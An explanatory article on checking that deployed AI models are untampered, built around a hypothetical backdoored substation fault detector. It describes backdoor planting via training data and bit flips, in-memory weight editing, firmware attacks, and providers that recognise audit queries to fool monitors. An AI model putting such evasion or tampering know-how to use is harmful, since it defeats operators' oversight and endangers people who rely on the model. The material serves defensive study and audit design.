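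An AI bill of materials is an inventory of a model's components, such as its datasets, base model and software libraries. The main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a computing cluster that reads a CycloneDX inventory and refuses a properly signed model because of its licence. The same mechanism could reject a model trained on a banned dataset, but only if the maker lists that dataset in the inventory.

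The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is best known for Content Credentials, signed records attached to photos and videos. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends them to models and datasets. A fine-tuned model's credential would list the base model and the extra training data as ingredients, each with a hash, and developers could also record intermediate versions saved during training. C2PA notes that SPDX 2.3 files are unsigned, so an attacker can edit them, and suggests protecting them with a credential. The guidance goes too far when it implies that training on credentialed data leads to "secure predictions", because the hash would still match if the vendor issued the credential for the recordings after the attacker had added the ripple.

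| Record | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OMS signature | A particular key or account signed exactly these files | That the model behaves as intended |
| SLSA provenance | A particular build system reported using this code and data | That the data was clean |
| AI bill of materials, if signed | The maker declared these components and licences | That the list is complete |
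| C2PA credential | The signer linked these files to particular datasets and earlier models | That those ingredients were sound |

CoSAI treats all such records as claims by an identifiable party, and users can decide whether to believe them. Its scheme also allows claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a named test. For example, an independent laboratory could sign a statement that the substation model with a given hash caught 98% of the faults in a particular set of recordings. The utility would then know who ran the test and which files they tested, though such a test can still miss a backdoor.

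## How can an operator check the model that is actually running?

The utility can check a signed weights file to verify what is on the disk, but the computer runs the model from a copy in working memory. If the computer has a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs thousands of multiplications at once, it usually makes another copy in the GPU's own memory. The model's answers then depend on that copy, which an intruder can change without changing the file.

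Hashing a model file before it runs doesn't detect later changes to the weights in memory. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. The security firm Eclypsium, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls it "an integrity gap". It lasts from when the software finishes hashing the file until the model shuts down, which at a substation could be months later. Operators can narrow the gap by checking the weights again in memory. They can also use hardware that keeps other programs out of that memory and reports what it has loaded.

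### How weights change in memory

An attacker can most easily tamper with a running model through software that already has access to it. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) tested a malicious Python module that rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory and corrupted its answers. The module used rank-one model editing, which replaces one layer's table of weights W with W + uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers. Researchers developed this technique to change individual facts in a language model while leaving most other answers alone, so a routine accuracy test could easily miss the change. Stojaczyk and Tinoco, who work for the GPU monitoring company Stealthium, argue that security tools built around the main processor miss this kind of attack.

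An attacker with no permission to write to the weights may still be able to change them. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of cells so rapidly that it disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and flips bits there. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first such attack on NVIDIA GPUs. According to *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026), this University of Toronto study showed that a single flipped bit could cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

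One flipped bit can do so much damage because of how computers store numbers. A common 16-bit format has a sign, a 5-bit exponent e and a 10-bit fraction f, and the value is ±2^(e−15) × (1 + f/1024). For a weight of 0.5, e is 14. Flipping the top bit of the exponent adds 16 to e and turns 0.5 into 32,768. That weight then dominates the others in its layer, and the error spreads through the rest of the model. Flipping the last bit of the fraction would only change 0.5 to about 0.5005.

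A model with 0.1% accuracy is an obvious case of sabotage, and engineers at the substation would soon notice the nonsense. Two other results bring attackers closer to subversion:

- OneFlip, which Kevin Townsend covered for SecurityWeek, plants a backdoor by flipping one well-chosen bit. So far the attacker has to know the model's weights to choose it, so a vendor that keeps its weights secret has some protection.
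- *GPUBreach* (2026) used flipped bits to corrupt the GPU's page tables, the records that control which program can reach which part of memory. The attacker could then read and write anywhere in GPU memory, and so could replace weights with chosen values.

The standard defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits alongside the data so that the hardware can repair small errors. It stopped GPUHammer, GPUBreach and two similar attacks. But it can slow a GPU by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory, and the GPUBreach paper reports that two cloud providers left it off by default. In September 2026, *GPUThor* (2026) described an attack that uses uneven access patterns to flip more bits on GPUs with error correction turned on. Operators should still turn on error correction, since it stops the simpler attacks and repairs ordinary memory faults.

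All of these Rowhammer attacks require the attacker to run a program on the victim's GPU, so they mainly threaten cloud servers that several customers share. A fault detector that runs on its own computer is harder to attack, and an intruder who could already run programs there would have simpler ways to disable the detector.

### Re-checking the weights

The most direct response is to hash the weights again while they are in memory. The operator records a reference hash just after a clean start and compares later hashes with it. (The hash of the original file may not match, because loading software often rearranges the weights or converts them to another number format.)

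Suppose the software checks the model every T minutes and an attacker's change lasts D minutes, with D shorter than T. If the attacker doesn't know the timing, the chance of catching the change is D/T. An hourly check would catch a five-minute change one time in twelve. An attacker who knows the schedule can put the original weights back just before each check, so the operator should vary the times at random.

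Checking one layer at a time spreads out the work and avoids a long interruption. If a model has 40 layers and the software checks one each second, it covers the whole model every 40 seconds. A mismatch also shows which layer to reload. A simple checksum, such as the sum of all the weights in a layer, could save time and would catch a single flipped bit. However, an attacker could raise one weight and lower another by the same amount to keep the sum unchanged, which a cryptographic hash would detect.

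*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, by Marcin Spoczynski and Marcela Melara of Intel Labs, proposes using GPUs to hash models that the main processor can't re-check quickly enough. Their software hashes many blocks in parallel and combines the results in a Merkle tree, so it can check a layer, a larger component or the whole model. If a model is spread over several GPUs, each one hashes its own share. One sample command repeats the check every 30 seconds and sends an alert if it finds a problem.

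Spoczynski and Melara write that this cuts the check of a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but the size of the gain is uncertain because their figures are inconsistent. Their estimate for a fleet of 10,000 models implies that an ordinary processor needs only about a minute per 100 gigabytes. They also claim that the GPU needs less than a millisecond per gigabyte, or less than a tenth of a second for the same model. That speed would take at least a third of the memory bandwidth of the fastest GPUs they mention, so "seconds" is the safer figure. The overhead could still be noticeable, since a three-second check run every 30 seconds would occupy the GPU for a tenth of the time. Spoczynski and Melara advise operators to schedule checks so that they don't delay the model's answers.

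The design is also less complete than its description suggests. Its sample loading code reads the file once to hash it and then opens it again to load the model, so an attacker who swapped the file between the two reads would get past the check. The design is supposed to prevent this kind of swap. Spoczynski and Melara list protection against tampering with the check itself as a future capability. That protection depends on Intel TDX Connect, which extends a processor's protected area to a GPU.

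Stealthium's tool instead traces each program that runs on the GPU back to the Python code that launched it. This could expose the malicious module even if the module restored the weights before the next hash. In October 2026, Stojaczyk and Tinoco described detecting the weight changes themselves as ongoing research.

All these checks run on the machine they are meant to check, so an intruder with full control of the substation computer could make the checking program report a match every time.

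### Remote attestation, step by step

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software and data it has loaded. It lets the utility's head office check the substation computer without taking its operating system's word for anything. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, explains the main components. For the substation model, the process could work like this:

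1. The computer starts from a root of trust, a small piece of hardware or built-in code that everyone has to trust without checking. In many machines it is code in memory that nobody can rewrite.
2. Each component measures the next one, meaning that it hashes it, before handing over control. The root of trust measures the firmware (the low-level software that starts the machine), the firmware measures the operating system, and so on up to the program that runs the model. That program can also measure the weights and the alarm threshold.
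3. A security chip combines the measurements in a register. Software can't overwrite the register and can only update it from R to H(R ‖ m), where H is a hash function, m is the new measurement and ‖ means joining the two together. Because each measurement comes before the component runs, malware can't erase the record of its own arrival.
4. Head office sends a random number that it has never used before. The security chip signs that number and the register's value with a private key that is supposed never to leave the chip. The random number stops an intruder from replaying yesterday's report.
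5. Head office checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurements with those of the system it approved.
6. If everything matches, a key server releases the key that decrypts the weights. A computer with altered software would have only an encrypted file that it can't use.

The report describes the system at start-up, so a report from 9:00 doesn't cover a change someone makes to a weight at 9:05. A trusted execution environment, which is meant to cover the time after start-up, is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can attest to what it runs. Even the operating system outside the protected area should be unable to read or change the program's memory. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* combines protected areas on ordinary processors with GPUs that support the same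 kind of isolation. Its design puts each workload in a small virtual machine, and the operator doesn't have to rewrite the application.

Isolation doesn't help if the approved software is unsafe. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* gives the example of a program with a function for exporting the weights. If the operator approves that program, the hardware will attest to it with the export function still in place. Likewise, if Stealthium's malicious module were part of the approved software, it would run inside the protected area with full access to the model.

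### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells this kind of isolation, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). The manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence that a machine must present to get the decryption key. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key server, both sign it. The manifest can also refer to an OpenSSF signature, which links its weights to the file the builder released.

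WCM adds two things to the basic attestation process. First, the protected program creates a temporary key pair, and the attestation report covers its public key. The server then encrypts the model key so that only that program can read it. An intruder who forwards another machine's valid report therefore gets nothing useful. Second, the program has to renew its permission regularly. If it doesn't, it must stop answering and wipe the key.

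OPAQUE designed WCM mainly to protect model makers from their customers. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE said, "WCM protects the model from the customer" (*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec, 2026). A utility could use the same mechanism to protect itself, since the key server would also withhold the key from a computer on which someone had replaced the program that runs the model.

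The public demonstration runs the key server and the protected program in a single ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key, so it does not test any of this on real chips. In Siddique's run, the server released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The code also passed all 91 checks in the accompanying test suite, but these use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The results therefore show that the code releases or refuses the key correctly when it receives accurate evidence. Siddique describes the test run as a self-test, not independent certification.

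OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. That is better evidence that the scheme works, but Pogorelec points out that a buyer would still need to test it on the machine they plan to use.

### Compromised firmware

Servers contain several small computers besides the main processor, each with its own firmware. A baseboard management controller lets staff restart and repair a server remotely. A data processing unit handles network and storage traffic. In October 2026 Eclypsium showed what an attacker could do by taking over one of these small computers. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes the demonstration as a partnership with NVIDIA.

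In one test, Eclypsium remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In another, an altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says that such an attack can take less than a minute and that users notice nothing, according to yam News's *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人* (2026).

However, the attack requires access to the management controller or data processing unit, and certain protective settings have to be off, according to Kalaycı (2026) in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*. An attacker who controls the data processing unit can then read and change the machine's memory. The host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, is still the easiest target, according to Geller (2026) in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*.

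NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about these scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says their effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them. These claims are compatible, and the practical risk depends largely on how many operators leave the protections off. Neither company seems to have published a figure. Eclypsium sells firmware security products, so it benefits if the threat looks serious, but two independent hardware experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible.

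Attestation can detect altered firmware only if the attestation report covers the component that contains the firmware. If head office checks measurements from the main processor alone, it won't detect a compromised management controller. A utility buying a server should therefore ask the vendor which components can attest to their own firmware.

### Physical attacks and the chip maker

Physical access is harder to defend against. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, in which the attacker inserts a device between a server's processor and its memory. TEE.fail used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to recover keys that recent Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. With one of these keys, an attacker can produce a valid report for a machine that is running something else. Intel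 and AMD responded that these products are not meant to protect against attacks that require physical access.

That response is defensible for a guarded data centre, but it offers little reassurance if the suspected attacker operates the machine. WCM has the same problem, because a verifier can't tell from a valid signature whether the key is still inside the chip or an attacker has extracted it. Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE refers users to the research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

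Attestation also requires trust in the chip maker. The maker certifies the key in each chip and decides when to revoke it, so anyone who stole the maker's signing key could make false reports look real. If researchers find a flaw in a hardware root of trust, the maker may be unable to patch chips it has already sold. Ruiloba Portilla therefore recommends keeping the root of trust as small and simple as possible.

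Egan observes in *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* that hardware vendors and cloud providers are writing the protocols for AI workloads with limited input from the wider security community. Extending protection from one processor to a cluster of AI chips requires faster attestation, secure connections between the chips and protection for each chip's memory. Relying on the maker's certificate does help against the counterfeit chips that Osborne warns about, because a counterfeit shouldn't have a key that the real maker has certified.

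### Data centres and field devices

A data centre has the staff and equipment to use most of these methods. A substation computer may have a modest processor, a weak network connection and nobody on site. A reasonable division would be:

| Measure | Data centre | Substation device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory errors | Turn on error correction and accept the loss of speed | Choose equipment with error correction |
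| Start-up | Attest processors, GPUs and management controllers before releasing keys | Use secure boot, and attestation if the device has a security chip |
| Checks in memory | Hash a layer at a time on the GPU, at random intervals | Hash the whole model about once a minute |
| Physical access | Control entry to the server rooms | Lock the cabinet and fit an alarm that reports when it opens |
| Failed check | Move the work to another server | Alert engineers and rely on conventional fault protection |

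The substation model is small, so the device can check it often without using much processor time. If the model takes up 50 megabytes and the device can hash 100 megabytes a second, one check takes half a second. Running it every minute would use less than 1% of the processor's time. An intruder who controlled the device could still fake the result, but the check would catch memory faults and less thorough attacks.

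Secure boot suits a device in a remote cabinet because it doesn't require storing a secret there. As Ruiloba Portilla explains, the device stores the manufacturer's public key in read-only memory and refuses to start firmware without a valid signature. A thief who opens the cabinet can read the public key but can't sign firmware with it. Attestation needs a private key on the device, and someone who extracted it could forge reports. But secure boot alone gives head office no evidence of what the device is running, so a utility with many unattended sites has good reason to pay for a security chip as well.

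WCM's renewal rule would be risky at a substation. A storm can damage equipment and cut the network connection at the same time, and a program that followed the rule would stop answering once its permission expired. The utility would then have no fault detector when it most needed one. A safer arrangement would let the model keep running and label its output as unverified until the connection returned.

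## Can an outsider verify a model without seeing inside it?

Suppose the vendor stops shipping the substation model and runs it on its own servers. The utility sends sensor readings over a network and gets back a probability that something is failing. It has no file to hash, and it can check the vendor's hardware only if the vendor offers attestation. Most customers of hosted language models are in the same position. Ruiloba Portilla points out that they have no proof that the model answering them is the one in their contract or the one that passed its safety tests.

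An outsider can still learn something by comparing answers. Stronger checks are possible if a trusted auditor holds a copy of the weights or the vendor supplies a mathematical proof with its answers.

### How many queries does it take?

During approval, the utility can save the model's answers to a large set of recordings. Later it resends a random selection of those recordings and checks whether the answers differ. If a change to the model alters a fraction p of all answers, one query misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A 95% chance of catching the change requires about 3/p queries.

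| Share of answers changed | Queries for a 95% chance of catching it |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion |

At one query a second, 3 billion queries would take 95 years. A rare trigger such as the planted ripple can easily make p that small, or even zero on natural recordings. The utility would then have to search for the trigger instead.

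More detailed answers make tampering easier to detect. If the vendor returns only "fault" or "normal", the utility sees no change until an answer flips. If the vendor returns the probability to four decimal places, the utility might notice that a recording that used to score 0.1309 now scores 0.1342. An attacker who adds a backdoor by retraining the model usually shifts many weights at once, so small differences like this are likely on ordinary inputs too. They won't appear if the attacker leaves the model unchanged and puts a small program in front of it that acts only when the ripple arrives.

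Some language-model services return similar detail in the form of log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) includes the introduction of a backdoor among the changes it aims to detect this way. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, supported returning between 5 and 20 of these values. (An endpoint is an address where a provider offers a particular model.)

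### Comparing answers that vary at random

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so an unchanged model can answer the same question differently each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole samples of answers. The auditor sends the same prompts to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, then estimates a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

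MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two answers from the trusted copy to the same prompt, b and b′ are two answers from the service, and E means the average. The function k counts the positions at which two texts have the same token or character. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets resemble each other as much as answers from the same set, and the MMD is close to zero. To decide how large an MMD is suspicious, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets produce a value as large as the original.

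With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed or watermarked the model. It almost always detected a completely different model, but it distinguished some closely related Llama models only about 75% of the time. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even though the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. That supports the idea that retraining a model for one purpose also changes its answers to unrelated prompts.

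*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results from the same test. On smaller models, the test caught compression less than 20% of the time. On larger ones, using the compressed model for only a fifth of requests cut detection to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. Asking a model to identify itself works even less well, because it can rarely give its exact version and a system prompt can make it give another name.

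### Cheaper tests

Later methods need much shorter answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs from one model to another. They ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted service.

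Suppose the real model answered 7 in 600 of its 1,000 stored answers, and the suspect service answers 7 only 15 times in 50. Across both sets, 58.6% of the answers are 7, so the service should have given that answer about 29 times. The chi-squared statistic adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over all the counts, which comes to about 17.7 here. A service running the real model would produce a value that high less than once in 30,000 tries. The software then averages tan[π(½ − p)] over the five questions, where p is the probability of such a result from a service running the real model. A single tiny p dominates this average, so a substitute model that differs clearly on only one question can still fail the test.

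Miao and colleagues substituted each of 16 current models for each of the others, a total of 240 combinations. In a closer look at four of the models, the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests. One audit of these models cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus at most 96 cents to collect the stored answers.

The test often failed a service that was running the right model with a different system prompt or output format. This is a false alarm for a customer who only wants to know which model is running. Sensitivity to such changes is useful for detecting tampering, since the test might detect an unauthorised prompt like the one added to Grok, but the auditor can't tell from the result what changed.

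In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for inputs on which the model is undecided between two tokens. If the tokens' scores differ by d, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), where T is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. At d = 0, the probability is 50%. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3% when d is 0.05. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make a model that picked each token about half the time pick the same one almost always.

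The software finds these "border inputs" by sending many short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce different answers. Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but rounding makes them common enough that the team found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

The measure of accuracy is AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a more suspicious score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On nine models with up to 9 billion parameters, hourly checks costing $2.20 a year reached 0.9, while the next-best method that used only the model's text reached 0.61 at the same cost. The AUC was still 0.87 when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning.

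### What audits of commercial services found

Some companies resell access to well-known models without the maker's permission, often to customers in countries the maker does not serve. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers and audited three of them. They used LLMmap, a tool that compares answers to set questions with a database of known models. In a controlled test, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutes. Model Equality Testing, another detection method, wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%.

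| Audit | Coverage | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | 31 endpoints offering Llama models, summer 2024 | 11 differed from Meta's published weights |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers | 11 appeared to run a different model |
| Chauvin and colleagues | 53 endpoints, monitored for 23 days | 8 showed lasting changes |

At a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the resellers' 24 endpoints would fail by chance on average, so some substitution looks very likely. The other two results are harder to interpret, because compression, a bug or an announced upgrade can produce the same signal as tampering. One of the eight lasting changes matched an entry in the provider's public changelog.

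Passing the fingerprint test is also only weak evidence that a model is working properly. LLMmap correctly identified Google's Gemini-2.5-flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through the resellers, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

### The fingerprinting paradox

These tests work only if the provider treats them like any other query. A dishonest provider could answer queries that look like tests with the approved model and all other queries with the altered one. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) proved that the queries best at revealing small changes are also easier to recognise.

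Let Δ be the share of test queries whose answers change after tampering, minus the same share for ordinary inputs. A large Δ lets the auditor use fewer queries, but it also means that test queries differ statistically from ordinary inputs, which can help a detector spot them. Hoque and colleagues showed that the best possible detector has a balanced accuracy of at least (1 + Δ)/2. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of test queries the detector flags and the share of ordinary inputs it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 50%. For one published method, Δ averaged 0.39, so the best possible detector would have a balanced accuracy of at least 69%.

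In practice, recognizing the auditor's queries was much easier than that. Hoque and colleagues tested five published methods for checking image classifiers against a provider that knew which method the auditor was using. The auditor needed 221 ordinary images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least ten changed answers. With specially designed queries, which the provider could filter out, the auditor needed about 2,600 for the best method and more than 700,000 for the worst.

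The theorem explains only part of this. The method with the smallest Δ was still among the easiest to recognise, and Hoque and colleagues attribute much of the problem to artefacts of how the methods generate images. Disguising the queries better could help, but their own attempt produced queries hardly more sensitive than ordinary images. In one case where the provider had prepared for a different method, sensitive queries kept their advantage, and the auditor needed only 66 of them.

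The study did not cover language models, but they seem likely to have similar problems. Repeated requests to pick a number do not resemble normal use, and Miao and colleagues list services that detect audits as an open problem. For the substation, the safest test queries are probably recordings of real faults that the vendor has never seen, mixed with live readings. These are hard to recognise as tests, but the utility would again need about 3/p of them.

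### Recomputing a sample of answers

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can check answers the service has already given. The auditor doesn't need special test queries, and the provider can't know in advance which answers the auditor will check.

Untampered copies of a model often give slightly different results on different machines, which makes it hard to detect tampering by comparing outputs. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), and different chips add numbers in different orders. In a language model, a tiny difference can change one word, which then changes everything after it. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services with random choice turned off, and the answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

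*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks the provider's text one token at a time. The verifier feeds the finished text into its own copy of the model and works out which token that copy would have chosen at each position. Because the verifier always continues from the provider's text, an early difference doesn't throw off the rest of the comparison. Processing a finished text is also typically three to five times faster than generating one.

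To choose tokens at random, many systems pick the token with the highest value of ℓ + T·g, where ℓ is the model's score for that token, T is the temperature and g is a random number. Software generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the verifier can reproduce them if the provider shares the seed. The verifier's choice then matches the provider's for more than 98% of tokens. Where the two differ, the verifier records how far the provider's token fell below its own first choice. Rounding tends to produce small gaps, while a different model produces larger or more frequent ones.

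Averaged over 300 tokens, these gaps identified 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999. Detecting that the model's temporary working data was stored at lower precision was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one of the three models, the standard score could not reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the verifier allowed for several types of hardware, because scores from honest machines already varied by about as much as the temperature change would shift them.

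If the provider also sends a compressed record of the model's internal values, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit compression. However, a cheating provider could write any text and then run the real model over it to create a matching record. The record shows only that the model processed the text, so the verifier still needs the seed to check that the model wrote it.

Sharing seeds requires the provider's cooperation. At temperature zero the model makes no random choices, so anyone with the weights can check a service today. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could behave honestly at that setting and cheat at others.

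The substation model makes no random choices, so its auditor needs only the weights, the settings and a tolerance for rounding. The model is small enough for an auditor to recompute every answer. Doing so would expose even a single altered alarm, however rare its trigger, as long as the attacker changed the model after approval. Recomputing a random 1% of answers would miss a single altered alarm 99 times in 100.

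### Proving an answer without revealing the weights

The vendor may refuse to give an auditor its weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, it could show that an answer came from a particular model while keeping the model secret. In outline:

1. The vendor commits to the weights w by publishing C = H(w ‖ r), where H is a hash function and r is a secret random number. It can't switch to different weights later without breaking the match with C, and C doesn't reveal the weights. (Practical systems use more elaborate commitments that make the next step easier.)
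2. The utility sends readings x. The vendor returns an answer y with a proof that it knows weights that match C and produce y from x. To build the proof, its software rewrites the model's arithmetic as a long list of equations and shows that they all hold.
3. The utility's software checks the proof against C, x and y. A false answer has only a negligible chance of passing.

Checking a calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns, gives a third table, D. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers. A checker can instead choose a random list of numbers, v, and compare A(Bv) with Dv, which takes about 50 million. If D is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems for neural networks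 use related random checks, with extra steps to hide the weights.

However, the vendor has to do far more work than it would to produce the answer alone. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited the zkLLM system, which needed 986 seconds to create the commitment for the 13-billion-parameter model Llama-2-13B and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. Another system took 2,646 seconds per token for a model about half that size. Karvonen and colleagues also repeat an estimate that zkLLM would need about 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proofs for a 2,000-token answer. That estimate is probably too high, because a vendor can reuse its commitment to the weights and might be able to prove a single pass over the finished text, but even a 13-minute proof is too slow for a chatbot.

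Proof systems have been getting faster. Gao and colleagues cited work from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by MobileNet, a small image model, so newer systems may well improve on the 2025 figures. If the substation model has about 25 million parameters, it is about 1/500 the size of Llama-2-13B and should take much less computation to prove. The vendor could send an alarm immediately and the proof later, or prove only a random sample that the utility picks after the answers arrive.

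A commitment can also let the utility check that live answers come from the model it tested. For this, the vendor proves that its acceptance-test answers came from the model behind C, and later proves the same for its live answers.

### Which method suits which outsider?

| | Fingerprint queries | Recomputed answers | Zero-knowledge proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | Queries, plus trusted reference answers | Weights, settings and usually the random seed | The vendor's cooperation, but not its weights |
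| Cost | From under a cent to about a dollar per audit | One pass through the model per checked answer | About 13 minutes of proving per pass for a 13-billion-parameter model |
| What a pass shows | The service behaved like the reference on those queries | The checked answers fit the trusted copy, allowing for rounding | The proven answers came from the committed model |
| Main weakness | The provider may recognise the queries | Someone outside the vendor must hold the weights | Proving is slow for large models |

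A customer with no bargaining power can use only fingerprint queries, which are cheap enough to run every day and good at catching careless substitutions. A utility negotiating a contract can also ask for hardware attestation, which would reduce the vendor's throughput only slightly (Cai and colleagues measured a loss of less than 3% on a busy server) but would require the utility to trust the chip maker. For a model as small as the substation's, the best arrangement is probably to give an independent auditor a copy of the weights and a log of every input and answer.

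All of these methods compare the service with a model that someone has already decided to trust, so none of them would reveal a backdoor planted before approval.

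## Can a backdoor learned in training be found?

If the labelling firm has planted the ripple, every copy of the substation model contains the backdoor, including the one the utility approved. The origin check is the hardest of the three because the utility has no clean version to hash or compare answers with, and has to judge the model without knowing what the trigger looks like or whether there is one.

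Researchers have tried to find backdoors by reconstructing triggers, examining a model's weights, monitoring its internal values, questioning the model and auditing its training. Some methods have found most of the backdoors that researchers planted to test them. But each method depends on assumptions about the trigger, and an attacker who knows those assumptions can try to design a trigger that violates them.

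### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger reconstruction, also known as trigger inversion, treats the search as an optimisation problem. The utility would collect recordings x of real faults and look for the smallest distortion δ that makes the model miss them:

minimise the average of L(f(x + δ), "normal") + λ‖δ‖

Here f is the model, L measures how far its output is from "normal", ‖δ‖ is the size of the distortion, and λ sets how much size counts. The software starts with a random δ and improves it step by step, much as training improves weights, but the weights stay fixed. A large enough distortion will fool any fault detector. If a tiny one hides nearly every fault, the model may well have a backdoor, and δ will probably look something like the ripple.

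The method assumes that one small, fixed trigger works on most inputs, so it works less well if the attacker uses several triggers or one that changes with the input.

The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of contests. The organisers trained clean and backdoored models and kept the test models secret. Research teams submitted software that estimated the probability that each model had a backdoor. The tasks included image recognition, text analysis, game playing and malware detection.

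Finding a trigger in text requires a different search method because words can't be changed in small steps. A team at Purdue University built PICCOLO, which represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary and adjusts those probabilities gradually. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words. On 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, PICCOLO reached an AUC of about 0.9.

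Computing time was another obstacle. One contest on object detection allowed 10 minutes per model, while several existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. The Purdue team cut the scanning time to a few hundred seconds, partly by dropping unpromising candidates early.

For large language models, the same team's BAIT reconstructs the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a response and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to every token that follows. This requires no knowledge of the trigger, but it assumes the response is a fixed text. BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model contest.

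### Classifying models by their weights

Another approach looks for backdoors without running the model. Researchers train many clean and backdoored models, then train a classifier to tell them apart from their weights alone. One simple version uses the 1,000 weights that best separate the two groups. It estimates the probability of a backdoor as 1/(1 + e^(−(a·w + b))), where w is the list of those weights and a and b come from training the classifier.

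Reese and colleagues report these AUCs for the best trigger-reconstruction entry and for the main version of that simple classifier:

| Contest | Trigger reconstruction | Weight classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Street signs, 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Game playing, 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game playing, randomised version, 2023 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

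In the 2023 object-detection contest, the weight classifier did little better than guessing. The earlier contest used two model structures and one dataset, while this one used several of each, so the weights varied for many reasons unrelated to backdoors.

The classifier assumes little about the trigger, but it needs example models that resemble the suspect one, with backdoors that resemble the attacker's. The order of the units also matters, because two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same task with their units in a different order. The 500th weight then has a different role in each. Sorting the weights by size raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of small image models, but lowered the score on models that had started from the same pre-trained weights.

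A vendor could afford to train a few hundred small fault detectors as examples. Nobody could do that for a leading language model.

### What TrojAI's high scores leave out

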